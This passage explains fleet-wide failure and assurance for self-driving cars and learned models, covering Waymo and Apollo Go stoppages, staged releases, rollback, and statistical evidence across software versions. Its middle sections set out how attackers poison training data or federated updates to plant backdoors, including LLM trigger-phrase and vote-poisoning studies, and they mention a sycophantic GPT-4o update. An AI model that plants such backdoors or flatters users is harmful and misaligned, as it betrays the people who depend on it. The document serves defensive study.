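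Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's account fits that description. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Learned components may have triggered the requests, but Waymo has published nothing that establishes this or traces the stoppages to training. Its remedies were an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to tell cars that a region has lost power.

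### Stoppages in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan and could not move. Reuters (2026) reported that police blamed a "system failure" and that a traffic officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, says that several following drivers ran into stopped cars and that one passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road. It attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud, which triggered each car's "minimal-risk" response of stopping where it was.

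If that is right, a sensible precaution for one car became a hazard when a hundred cars took it together, but Baidu has not confirmed the explanation. A draft Chinese national standard would require cars to handle a lost connection on their own. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September that the service was back in some outlying districts but that the company had still not disclosed the cause or the remedy, so outsiders cannot tell whether a learned model played any part. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reported that China had suspended new robotaxi licences, which affected other companies too. China resumed issuing them only in July.

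On 4 July, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco. Some ran out of power, and crews towed them away, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. The shared condition was a crowd, and a long wait in traffic can drain many cars' batteries at about the same time, regardless of what software they run.

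### Whether fixes spread as fast as faults

The network that spreads a fault through a fleet can also deliver the fix quickly. Tesla corrected 11,687 cars in under a week, whereas owners of older cars have to visit a garage for a repair. This speed is a strong argument in favor of fleets when failures are scattered. Suppose a defect causes one failure per million miles in a fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving 200 miles a day. The fleet covers 800,000 miles daily and would have about 290 such failures in a year, or about 11 if the operator removes the defect within two weeks.

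Before a fix can be installed, however, somebody has to notice the fault, find its cause, and write and test a correction. In Waymo's construction-zone recall, installation took only 13 days of the eleven weeks between the first event and the last update. A fix also may not reach the units that need it most. CrowdStrike withdrew its file after 78 minutes, but some computers crashed again before they could download the replacement. The company's statement, reproduced in Business in Words (2024), offered a manual workaround for these computers. CrowdStrike needed ten days to get about 99% of its Windows installations back online.

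Speed also has drawbacks. For part of a weekend, some Tesla drivers had no automatic emergency braking. An engineer who tests a correction in one night also has little time to find what it breaks.

Fast updates shorten the time a fault lasts, but they don't limit how many units it hits at once. If a fault disables the whole fleet within an hour, the harm comes before anyone can write a fix. To limit the number of units hit, an operator has to keep some units different from the rest.

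### Different models in different units

An operator could train four models and give each to 1,000 cars. Suppose each model has its own fault that stops all its cars on one day in 1,000, and the four models fail independently. A group of 1,000 cars would then stop about every 250 days. The average would remain 4 car stops per day, but all 4,000 cars would almost never stop together.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independent failures for ordinary software in 1986. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification, and Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. Individual versions were very reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would produce.

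Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 why this should happen. Some inputs are harder than others, so programmers who never meet still make mistakes in the same places. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written version fails on input x, and let p be its average over all inputs. Then:

chance that two versions both fail = average of θ(x)² = p² + variance of θ(x)

Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each version fails on a tenth of those and on none of the rest. A single version then fails with probability 0.001, and two versions fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001. This is 100 times what it would be if their failures were independent, and almost exactly what the beta-factor model gives for β = 0.1.

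Learned models often have much more in common than those students' programs did. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one benchmark, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. In a fleet, all four models would probably train on the same deployment data and share its gaps, including the quiet errors that never trigger an upload. In their survey of world models, Wang and colleagues warn of a similar problem inside a single unit. When one network both predicts the future and chooses the action, the shared data and internal representations can make both functions fail together.

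Running different models can still help. Knight and Leveson showed that separately written program versions do not fail independently, but most inputs that made one version fail did not make all the others fail. The larger obstacle is probably that each of the four models would need its own tests and would gather only a quarter of the fleet's miles. Using different models also would not have prevented the power outage in San Francisco.

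### Shadow mode

In *shadow mode*, an operator runs a new version on a car's live sensor data while the old version keeps driving, and records where their choices differ. This tests the new version on real roads in every city where the fleet operates, without any passenger depending on its decisions. It can reveal software crashes, overloaded processors and obvious misperceptions. If the new version would brake for no reason, as Tesla's cars did in 2021, a shadow run could show this before that version controls a car.

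When versions disagree, someone still has to decide which was right. At one disagreement per 100 miles, the example fleet would produce 8,000 a day. Most would be harmless, such as one version braking half a second earlier.

Shadow mode cannot show how other people would have reacted to the new version. Suppose a car approaches a merge beside a van. The old version slows down, and the van moves in ahead. The new version would have sped up to take the gap. The van's driver might have yielded, or might have moved in anyway and hit the car. The recording contains only the driver's response to a car that slowed. A few seconds later, the real car is somewhere the new version would not have put it, so the rest of the recording does not show the situation the new version would have faced.

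Compounding errors also stay hidden, because the new version never has to recover from its own mistakes. Simulated traffic can supply the missing reactions, but the result is only as good as the simulator's predictions of how human drivers behave.

### Staged release

The operator can observe real reactions only by letting the new version drive. In a *staged release*, the operator sends it to a small part of the fleet first and widens the release only if no problem appears. CrowdStrike adopted staged release for its rule files after the crash. A new file now goes to a small test group and then to wider and wider "rings" of customers. After each step, the company waits and examines data from the machines before continuing, and it can withdraw the file at any point.

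How much a trial can find depends on the miles it covers. If a defect appears at a constant average rate, and one appearance doesn't make another more likely, the chance of meeting it at least once is:

P(detect) = 1 − exp(−rate × miles)

A trial of 100 cars, each driving 200 miles a day for 7 days, covers 140,000 miles. The last column shows the same defect in the full fleet of 4,000 cars.

| Defect appears once per | Expected appearances in the trial | Chance that the trial meets it | In the full fleet |
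|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 miles | 14 | over 99.999% | 80 times a day |
| 100,000 miles | 1.4 | 75% | 8 times a day |
| 1 million miles | 0.14 | 13% | almost daily |
| 5 million miles | 0.028 | 3% | about weekly |

The trial will almost surely encounter the common defect and almost surely miss the rarest, which appears once in 5 million miles. The whole fleet would then encounter that defect about once a week. For a 95% chance of encountering it, the operator needs about 15 million miles of driving, which would take 100 cars more than two years and the whole fleet 19 days. Expanding the release in steps is a compromise. If the release runs on 100 cars, then 400, then 1,500, for a week each, the cars cover 2.8 million miles and have a 43% chance of encountering the defect.

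The formula also assumes that somebody recognises the defect when it appears. If people or triggers notice only a fraction q of its appearances, the chance of detection falls to 1 − exp(−q × rate × miles). In the lane-closure example, the upload rate for quiet errors was 2%. With q at 2%, the trial's chance of detecting even the defect that appears once per 10,000 miles drops from near certainty to 24%. OpenAI's trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update was a worse case because users liked the fault.

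Some faults appear only in certain conditions, so their rate per mile is not meaningful. A week without a power cut gives no information about how the cars handle one, however many take part, and a trial in Phoenix in June cannot test driving in snow. Operators have to create such conditions in simulation or on a closed track. After the San Francisco outage, Koopman argued that regulators should demand proof that a fleet can handle an earthquake (quoted in Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

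A small trial also misses faults that depend on fleet size. In the calculation with 20 remote assistants, 100 cars that ask every 15 minutes would send about 7 requests a minute, far below the 40 that the assistants can answer. A trial of that size could run through an entire blackout without a queue forming. The operator would have to test the support system separately, by flooding it with simulated requests.

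When a release fixes a known hazard, most of the fleet still runs the old version during the trial, so the operator may have to shorten the stages or narrow the ODD.

### Rollback

When a stage goes badly, operators usually respond with a *rollback*, a return to the previous version. Airlines did this on many Airbus A320s in November 2025. The old version already has a service record, so operators can usually restore it sooner than they can write and test a correction. But it must still work with the current maps, hardware and data formats, and the units must be able to receive it. An operator that has never practised a rollback may discover during an emergency that one of these conditions isn't met.

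Rollback also brings back the faults that the update removed. If a release fixes a dangerous error at lane closures but causes false braking elsewhere, the operator has to choose between two known hazards or restrict where the cars drive. Rollback also does not fix faults that both versions share. Going back one version would probably not have helped Waymo in the power cut, since the confirmation requests dated from its early deployment.

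Units that ran the withdrawn version have uploaded recordings of its behaviour. If these enter the next training set as examples of good driving, the fault may return in a later release, so the operator needs to know which version produced each recording. Deleting them all would be a mistake, because they include the best examples of what the next version must not do.

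## Poisoning through shared data and federated updates

A withdrawn release can leave misleading recordings in the training data by accident, and an attacker can put them there on purpose. *Data poisoning* is the deliberate corruption of training data or updates to change what a model learns. In an untargeted attack, the attacker only wants to make the model worse in general. Other attackers plant a *backdoor*, which is wrong behaviour that appears only in the presence of a chosen cue, called the trigger (unrelated to the upload triggers that select recordings). A backdoored model can pass every test that doesn't include the cue.

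### What a fleet adds

A fleet that learns from pooled data is easier to reach than a single car, because an attacker can influence the training data without access to the target cars. The attacker can buy a unit and use it to send manipulated data to the training process, or stage a roadside scene for other owners' cars to record. If the product learns from ratings, the attacker can submit false ones. The company then sends the affected model to every unit in its regular updates.

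*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who wants cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. Fooling an ordinary model would require visibly altering hundreds of billboards, but a backdoor in the shared model would make every car misread the unaltered advertisement. This would be a common-cause failure whose timing the attacker could choose, for example by waiting for the advertising campaign to start.

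Poisoning a model with false feedback takes the least equipment. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user can change a language model's behaviour for everybody with only prompts and the upvote and downvote buttons. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the user can upvote the harmful ones when they appear. Models trained on such votes learned invented facts, less secure coding habits and false financial news. Honest votes can also make a model's behaviour worse, as they probably did in the GPT-4o update.

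### How many poisoned examples it takes

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a share of the training data. If an attack requires poisoning 0.1% of the data, a larger dataset offers more protection, because the attacker must plant ten times as many recordings when the fleet has ten times as many.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this on language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each from scratch on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so the largest model's training set had over 20 times as much text as the smallest's. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models in total, including some of the two smallest sizes on half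 or double the usual amount of text.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although those 250 made up 0.0035% of the text for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest. An attack counted as successful if perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is, rose by 50 after the trigger. It rose by more than 200 at every model size.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a language model into an assistant. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

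A likely reason is that clean data rarely contains the trigger, so nothing in it directly contradicts the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of training steps that include poison. But when they continued training on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that varied with how they had planted it.

This result doesn't cover every kind of poisoning. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analyses an attacker who adds false preferences to make a model adopt a complete target behaviour, and its bounds on the amount of false data needed depend on how much data already exists. That attacker has to outweigh honest examples of the same situations, whereas a backdoor can use a cue that the honest examples carry no information about.

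### From documents to sensor recordings

Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours in text models of up to 13 billion parameters. They didn't test whether the backdoors would survive realistic safety training, and they left open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data. It is therefore uncertain whether 250 poisoned recordings could backdoor a driving model.

The closest evidence comes from robots that run vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) poisoned 1% of the demonstrations for such a model. In one set of simulated tasks, the robot then carried out the attacker's multi-step task in 86.4% of trials when the trigger was present, and still succeeded at 95.2% of its normal tasks without it. They warn that at low poisoning rates, ordinary training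 can interfere with learning the backdoor, which seems to conflict with the idea that clean data hardly matters. In a fleet with a million recordings, poisoning 1% would take 10,000 recordings, 40 times as many as Souly's 250. Both results could be right, because redirecting a robot through a whole task is much harder to learn than producing gibberish.

Physical cues can also trigger backdoors. *AttackVLA* (2025) describes a backdoor that combines an object in the scene with words in the instruction, tested in simulation and on real robots. In *State Backdoor* (2026), the cue is the starting position of the robot's arm, so screening the images for strange objects would not reveal it. The attacker there can change the training data but knows nothing about the model or the training process, much like a person who contributes recordings to a fleet. The attack only aims to make the robot drop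 the object or miss the bin. Kalra et al. (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, found that small, simple edits to recorded demonstrations can plant a backdoor in a model that learns by imitation. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) points out that robotics enthusiasts now share such recordings openly, so a single malicious contributor can reach everyone who trains on them.

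An attacker targeting a car fleet faces two obstacles that these experiments leave out. The first is controlling the label. Souly's attacker writes the whole document, including the bad behaviour after the cue, while someone who stages a roadside scene controls only what the cameras see. Waymo generates the better action itself, so the attacker would also have to make that step produce a bad action. A car owner is in a stronger position if the fleet learns by copying drivers, because the owner's driving is the label.

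The other obstacle for an attacker is the upload filter, but it can also work in the attacker's favor. In the lane-closure example, with its invented rates, cars upload 1% of uneventful passes, so an attacker needs about 25,000 staged passes to get 250 recordings into the pool. If hard braking has a 90% chance of upload, about 278 staged events are enough. A filter that looks for rare and alarming events therefore makes poisoning easier for anyone who can stage them. None of these studies measured how strong this effect is in a real fleet.

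### Defending a pool of recordings

A *provenance record* lists which unit made a recording, when, where and with which software version, and what the company later did with the recording. It doesn't prevent the first attack, but if a car turns out to be compromised, engineers can use the record to find all the data it contributed, remove that data and retrain. A cryptographic signature can verify that a particular car's camera made the recording, but not that the scene was unstaged. Provenance also conflicts with privacy measures such as Tesla's unlinked clips, because they hide an attacker's identity too.

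A *per-unit quota* limits how much data each unit can contribute. If an attacker needs 250 recordings and the quota is five, they need 50 cars instead of one. A quota is easy to implement, and there is good evidence for it in federated learning. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) found that a reasonable cap on each participant's data makes untargeted data poisoning nearly harmless. However, a quota does little about a staged scene on a busy road, because 50 cars that the attacker doesn't control may drive past it in an hour. The operator could also set a quota for each location, but this would throw away genuine recordings of dangerous junctions, which the fleet needs most.

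The operator can also keep *held-out trusted data*, recorded by its own staff and never mixed with uploads. For example, it can train with and without a batch of uploads and reject the batch if it worsens results on the trusted data. This test works against crude attacks, but it fails against a backdoor if the trusted data doesn't contain the cue, and the attacker can choose a cue that is unlikely to appear there. The test can also reject legitimate data from unfamiliar conditions. A batch from a city with unusual tram signals might slightly worsen results in the cities that the trusted data covers.

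### How one update can outweigh the rest

In federated learning, an attacker who controls a unit can write its model update directly, without altering any recordings. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) calls this *model poisoning* and distinguishes it from data poisoning in the narrow sense, where the attacker changes the unit's training data. A directly written update can contain any numbers, while an update computed from real data has a limited range of possible values.

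Suppose seven cars, each with the same number of examples, take part in a round of federated averaging. Each reports how much it would change one parameter. Car A has driven through the new junction, cars B to F have driven on ordinary streets, and an attacker controls car G.

| Car | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported change | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −8.6 |

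Without car G, the average is 1.6/6, or about 0.27. With it, the average is (1.6 − 8.6)/7 = −1.0. The attacker wanted −1.0, so car G reported −8.6, which offsets the other six cars' total of 1.6 and leaves −7 to be divided by seven. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that a single bad participant can force any result if the server combines the updates with any fixed set of non-zero weights.

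Bagdasaryan and colleagues used the same principle to plant backdoors while keeping the model accurate on its main task. With one attacker in one round, an image classifier reached 100% backdoor accuracy, meaning that it gave the attacker's answer on all of the attacker's chosen inputs. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, 8 compromised participants were enough for 50% backdoor accuracy, whereas an attacker who could change only the training data needed 400.

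### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

*Robust aggregation* replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of a minority of bad updates. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses two such rules, which treat each parameter separately.

- The *coordinate-wise median* sorts the reported values for a parameter and takes the middle one.
- The *coordinate-wise trimmed mean* sorts them, removes a fraction β from each end, and averages the rest.

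Blanchard and colleagues' rule, *Krum*, compares whole updates instead. It assumes that at most f of the n participants are bad.

1. For each update, the server computes the squared distance to every other update, across all parameters.
2. It adds up the n − f − 2 smallest of these distances. The total is the update's score.
3. It uses the update with the lowest score and ignores all the others.

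In the example with f = 1, each score is the sum of four distances. Car C's nearest neighbours are D, B, E and F, so its score is 0 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03. Car D has the same score, car A scores 2.90 and car G scores about 303. Krum breaks the tie by choosing the lower-numbered car, C.

| Rule | Bad units it assumes | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | None | −1.00 |
| Median | Less than half | 0.10 |
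| Trimmed mean, one value cut from each end | No more than the share cut from each end | 0.12 |
| Krum, f = 1 | 2f + 2 < n | 0.10 |

Yin and colleagues tested their rules, the median and the trimmed mean, on handwritten digits with 40 machines, 5% of which had wrong labels. With plain averaging, the wrong labels reduced a simple classifier's accuracy from 88.0% to 76.8%. The median kept it at 87.2% and the trimmed mean at 86.9%. The machines with wrong labels sent reports of moderate size, so a check for absurdly large numbers would have missed them.

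Yin and colleagues also proved a limit that no rule can beat. If m machines hold n examples each and a share α of the machines is bad, the error is at least of the order of

α/√n + 1/√(nm)

With 100 examples per machine and 5% of machines bad, α/√n is 0.005. The term 1/√(nm) is 0.016 with 40 machines and 0.0016 with 4,000. Adding machines while the bad share stays at 5% therefore improves the model but does not reduce the attacker's part of the error.

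Having more parameters can make a model more vulnerable to poisoning. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) shows that, under weaker assumptions about the data, the worst-case error of the median and trimmed mean grows with the square root of the number of parameters. For a million parameters, that is a factor of 1,000 compared with the best possible rules. The error grows because an attacker can shift each parameter slightly, and the shifts add up.

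### When an honest car looks like an attacker

In the example, all three robust rules defeat car G's attack but also lose the information from car A. The trimmed mean cuts A's report, Krum discards it, and the median is 0.10 whether A reports 0.2 or 1.0. Car A is the only car that has seen the new junction, and the loop exists to learn from such cars.

The rules can't tell the two cars apart because they evaluate an update by its distance from the others. Blanchard and colleagues' proof assumes that honest participants draw their data from the same distribution, but cars don't, since some drive in snow and others never will. The published version of the work, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), lists biases in local data among the causes of failure, along with software bugs and attackers. That classification is reasonable if the aim is to protect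 the average case, but car A's data is valuable to a fleet because of its bias.

Robust aggregation can severely reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues unevenly divided CIFAR10, a standard set of photographs, among 1,000 simulated participants. Plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy, the median 84.2% and Krum 46.9%. Multi-Krum, which averages several updates that Krum would select, reached 86.2%. Multi-Krum was long popular despite having no theoretical guarantee. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gives the first proof that it is robust.

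The trimmed mean lost no accuracy in Shejwalkar's comparison, but overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance on rare cases. Suppose an operator samples 50 cars per round and discards the highest and lowest 10% of values for each parameter. This removes the five highest values, so a learned change that would raise a parameter sharply has no direct effect until at least six of the 50 cars report it. That could take a long time if the change comes from a junction that only one car in a thousand drives through.

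*Norm bounding* shrinks any update above a size limit down to that limit, then averages as usual. With a limit of 1.0 in the example, car A's report keeps its full value and car G's becomes −1.0. The lesson and the attack cancel each other, so the average is 0.6/7, or about 0.09. When *FedSurrogate* (2026) flags an update as malicious, it replaces only the layers where backdoors tend to concentrate with the same layers from the most similar trusted participant, and keeps the rest. If it flags car A by mistake, some of A's experience survives, unless the new lesson is in the replaced layers.

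### Whether anyone could do this to a real fleet

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, attacked the robust rules themselves. Their attacker estimates which way the shared model would move without an attack and pushes it the other way, while staying close enough to the honest updates for the rule to accept the result. The damage from each round is small but accumulates. The attacker controlled 20 of 100 devices and saw only the data and models on those 20. On handwritten digits, a neural network's error rate rose from 11% to 75% under Krum, from 6% to 14% under the trimmed mean, and from 6% to 28% under the median.

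Fang and colleagues tested a defence that discards updates which raise the loss on a trusted validation set. It worked well against the attack on the trimmed mean but not against the one on Krum. Watching for a sudden jump in training error wouldn't reveal the attack, because the error kept falling during it, though to a higher final level. Greater differences between the devices' data generally made the attack more effective, so the diversity of a real fleet makes it harder to defend. *Stealth by Conformity* (2025) likewise finds that robust rules remain vulnerable to an attacker who adapts to them and stays within the range of honest updates.

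Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of them at Google, replied that such attackers are unrealistic. Earlier studies had assumed control of up to 25% of participants, which for Gboard, with about a billion installations, means up to 250 million phones. Shejwalkar's group considers 0.1% a practical upper limit for an attacker who only changes data, and 0.01% for one who has to break into devices and write updates. They add that a team skilled enough to run such an operation could make money more easily by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud.

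At those levels, the attacks did much less damage. On CIFAR10 with plain averaging, data poisoning by 0.1% of participants reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%, and model poisoning by 0.01% reduced it to 82.9%. With the default of 1,000 participants, 0.01% is a tenth of a participant, so the last figure deserves less weight. With norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most settings, even when 1% of participants were malicious. Random selection provides part of the protection, because the server picks so few participants per round that most rounds include no attacker.

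This argument is strong for phone keyboards but weaker for a small fleet of cars, because a percentage of compromised units that would be implausible among a billion phones can amount to only a few cars.

| Fleet | Units | Share held by one unit | Units needed for 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard | about 1 billion | 0.0000001% | 200 million |
| The example robotaxi fleet | 4,000 | 0.025% | 800 |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | 96 | 1% | 20 |
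| Wang and colleagues' robots | 16 | 6% | 4 |

The two robot teams pool their data instead of using federated learning, but the arithmetic would be the same if they switched. One car in a fleet of 4,000 is 0.025% of the fleet, which already exceeds Shejwalkar's 0.01%. But robotaxis belong to their operator, so a stranger can't buy one. Shejwalkar and colleagues similarly argue that when banks and hospitals train a model together, contracts and professional maintenance make a break-in unlikely. Fleets of privately owned cars have less of both protections.

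The reply also covers only untargeted attacks, and Shejwalkar and colleagues state that simple mislabelling can still plant a backdoor in systems with state-of-the-art defences. Bagdasaryan's 8 attackers among 80,000 participants are 0.01%, the level that Shejwalkar and colleagues accept as practical. The system those 8 attacked used plain averaging, and norm bounding would have made their task harder. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) considers replacing the whole model in this way less realistic than submitting poisoned updates over many rounds, and notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade as honest training continues. A fleet with a norm bound and quotas is probably safe from general sabotage by a few units, but there is much less reason to be confident that it is safe from backdoors.

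*Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) proposes a system in which cars jointly train a model to detect cyberattacks. The server excludes updates that deviate strongly from the majority and records the provenance of each one. The system remains at risk if the majority is dishonest, and for that case the proposal relies on separate monitoring of detection accuracy across the fleet. *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that standard robust aggregation rules struggle when cars learn continuously by trial and error. Honest updates keep changing as the cars' behaviour changes, which makes malicious updates harder to detect.

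### Secure aggregation

All these rules require access to individual updates, which operators may have promised not to inspect because an update can reveal a lot about the data behind it. *Secure aggregation* is a cryptographic method that lets the server learn the sum of the updates without seeing the individual ones.

Suppose cars A, B and C want to report 1.0, 0.0 and 0.1. Each pair first agrees on a secret random number, which one car adds to its report and the other subtracts. A and B agree on 7, A and C on 3, and B and C on 4.

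- A sends 1.0 + 7 + 3 = 11.0
- B sends 0.0 − 7 + 4 = −3.0
- C sends 0.1 − 3 − 4 = −6.9

The server adds these up and gets 1.1, the correct sum, because each secret number is added once and subtracted once. The server can't work out anything useful from the separate reports. Real protocols use a form of arithmetic that makes each report look completely random, and they must also handle cars that lose their connection halfway through.

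Secure aggregation hides an attacker's −8.6 from the server just as it hides an honest 0.1. Without access to the individual values, the server can't compute a median or measure the distances that Krum needs. Bagdasaryan and colleagues conclude that secure aggregation makes their attack easier, since the server can neither detect a strange update nor trace it to a participant. A size limit that each car applies to its own update doesn't help, because the attacker controls the software on car G.

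Cryptographers have looked for ways to check an update without revealing it. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) combines secure aggregation with a Krum-type selection rule. Participants split their updates into encoded pieces, from which the system can compute the distances between updates, and commit to their values in advance so that they can't change them later. A simpler idea is to require each car to send a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that the hidden update is within the size limit and reveals nothing else. The published programs in Google's sealed Gboard hardware could also, in principle, apply quotas and filters to data that no person can see.

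These methods only partly resolve the conflict. Proving that an update is small doesn't rule out a patient attacker, whose updates would also be small. Private Krum discards car A's lesson, just as ordinary Krum does. Investigators who find a backdoor a year later still can't trace it unless the system keeps individual updates in a recoverable form.

### What a defender can claim

An assurance case can include firm claims about influence. If a norm bound of 1.0 applies and an attacker controls 2 of the 50 cars in a round, the attacker's reports add at most 2 × 1.0/50 = 0.04 to the average change. A quota similarly supports a claim about the most recordings any one car can have in the training set. Engineers can check both claims by reading and testing the code.

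The same bound is much less reassuring over many rounds. If those two cars took part in 500 rounds and always pushed the same way, their pushes could add up to 20, unless honest updates pulled the model back. Honest updates usually do, but the evidence is experimental. Shejwalkar and colleagues ran their strongest attack on norm bounding for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of participants compromised, and accuracy fell by less than 5%. An assurance case could cite such an experiment if it used the operator's own model and the best known attacks, and if the operator repeated it when better attacks appeared.

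Every claim of this kind also depends on an assumed number of bad units, which no aggregation rule can verify. Support for that assumption has to come from ordinary security measures: keys that an owner can't extract from the car, checks that each unit runs unmodified software, and limits on how many units one buyer can register. UN Regulation 155, which requires carmakers to manage cybersecurity, overlaps with these measures. Even perfect security in the cars provides no assurance against staged scenes, because the cars that record them haven't been tampered with.

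Mathematical certificates exist for small problems. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) certifies robustness against an attacker who watches the training and adapts to it, and tests the method on a model that predicts how helpful users will find an answer. That model is a weighted sum of features from a fixed language model. A driving network is far more complicated, so an operator can't apply the certificate to it directly.

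Passing tests doesn't show that a model has no backdoor. Enough miles in a staged release will reveal an ordinary defect, but an attacker decides how often a backdoor's trigger appears and can keep it off the roads until the release has reached every car. Even a billion miles without a failure would therefore be weak evidence that the model has no backdoor. Searching the model for triggers may find some backdoors, but a failed search doesn't prove that there are none.

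An operator can make a stronger claim about recovery. With complete provenance records, it can promise that if a car is found to be compromised, engineers will need no more than, say, a day to identify every release trained on that car's data. It can rehearse this search with a harmless marked recording. Without such records, the operator can't know whether a rollback will remove the effects of the poisoned data, because the previous release may have learned from the same data.

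## How much evidence from one version carries over to the next

When a new release reaches the whole fleet, it has had at most a short road trial. The operator may have hundreds of millions of miles from earlier releases. Whether those miles support a claim about the new release depends on how much driving the claim requires and on what the operator can show about how the releases differ.

### Miles needed for a single version

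For fatal crashes, as for the defects in a staged release, the chance of driving a given distance without one is exp(−rate × miles). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below some limit, the operator needs a death-free run so long that a car at the limit would have had only a 5% chance of completing it:

exp(−rate × miles) = 1 − confidence

miles = −ln(1 − confidence) / rate

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how many miles vehicles must drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the US human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The result is −ln(0.05)/0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. If one death occurs along the way, the requirement rises to about 435 million.

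The example fleet of 4,000 cars drives 800,000 miles a day, so it would need about 344 days without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human rate. If the operator releases a new version every month, each version gathers only 24 million miles. After a month without a death, the operator can then conclude, with the same confidence, only that the rate is at most 12.5 deaths per 100 million miles (2.996/24 million), which is more than 11 times the human rate.

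The 95% describes how demanding the test is, not the probability that the car is safe. The formula also treats all miles as independent, which is doubtful when 4,000 cars share the same faults.

### Restarting, pooling or discounting

After twelve monthly releases and no deaths, the operator has logged 288 million miles, of which the current release drove 24 million. The bound on the current release's death rate depends on how the operator counts the other 264 million.

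| Older miles | Miles counted | Upper bound, deaths per 100 million miles | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 24 million | 12.5 | Earlier releases give no information about this one |
| Counted at half weight | 156 million | 1.9 | An old mile is worth half a new one |
| Counted in full | 288 million | 1.04 | Every release has the same rate |

IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions of use. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, think it reasonable to object that small changes can radically reduce reliability but rarely do, so the old experience is still relevant. The difficulty is working out how relevant it is.

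Pooling data from every release fails if one release is much worse than the rest. Suppose the first eleven releases never cause a death and the twelfth causes an average of 5 deaths per 100 million miles. There is still a 30% chance that the twelfth causes no deaths during its month on the road. In that case, the true rate for the only version in use would be almost five times the pooled bound of 1.04 deaths per 100 million miles.

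Discounting avoids both extremes, but someone has to choose the weight. Insurers face the same problem when they blend a customer's own claims record with other data. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies their method, credibility weighting, to robotaxis whose ODD changes. The half weight in the table is a guess that can't be checked using the 264 million miles driven on old software.

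### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference starts from a *prior*, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with the evidence. When the evidence contains no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and an assessor who picks a mathematically convenient one may add optimism by accident. *Conservative Bayesian inference* (CBI) asks the assessor only for beliefs that they can defend. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to self-driving cars:

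1. The assessor sets a required rate p, here the human 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and a stricter engineering goal ε, here 100 times lower.
2. The assessor states a confidence θ, held before road testing, that the car meets the goal. It could rest on simulation, on checks of the car's safety subsystems and on how similar systems turned out.
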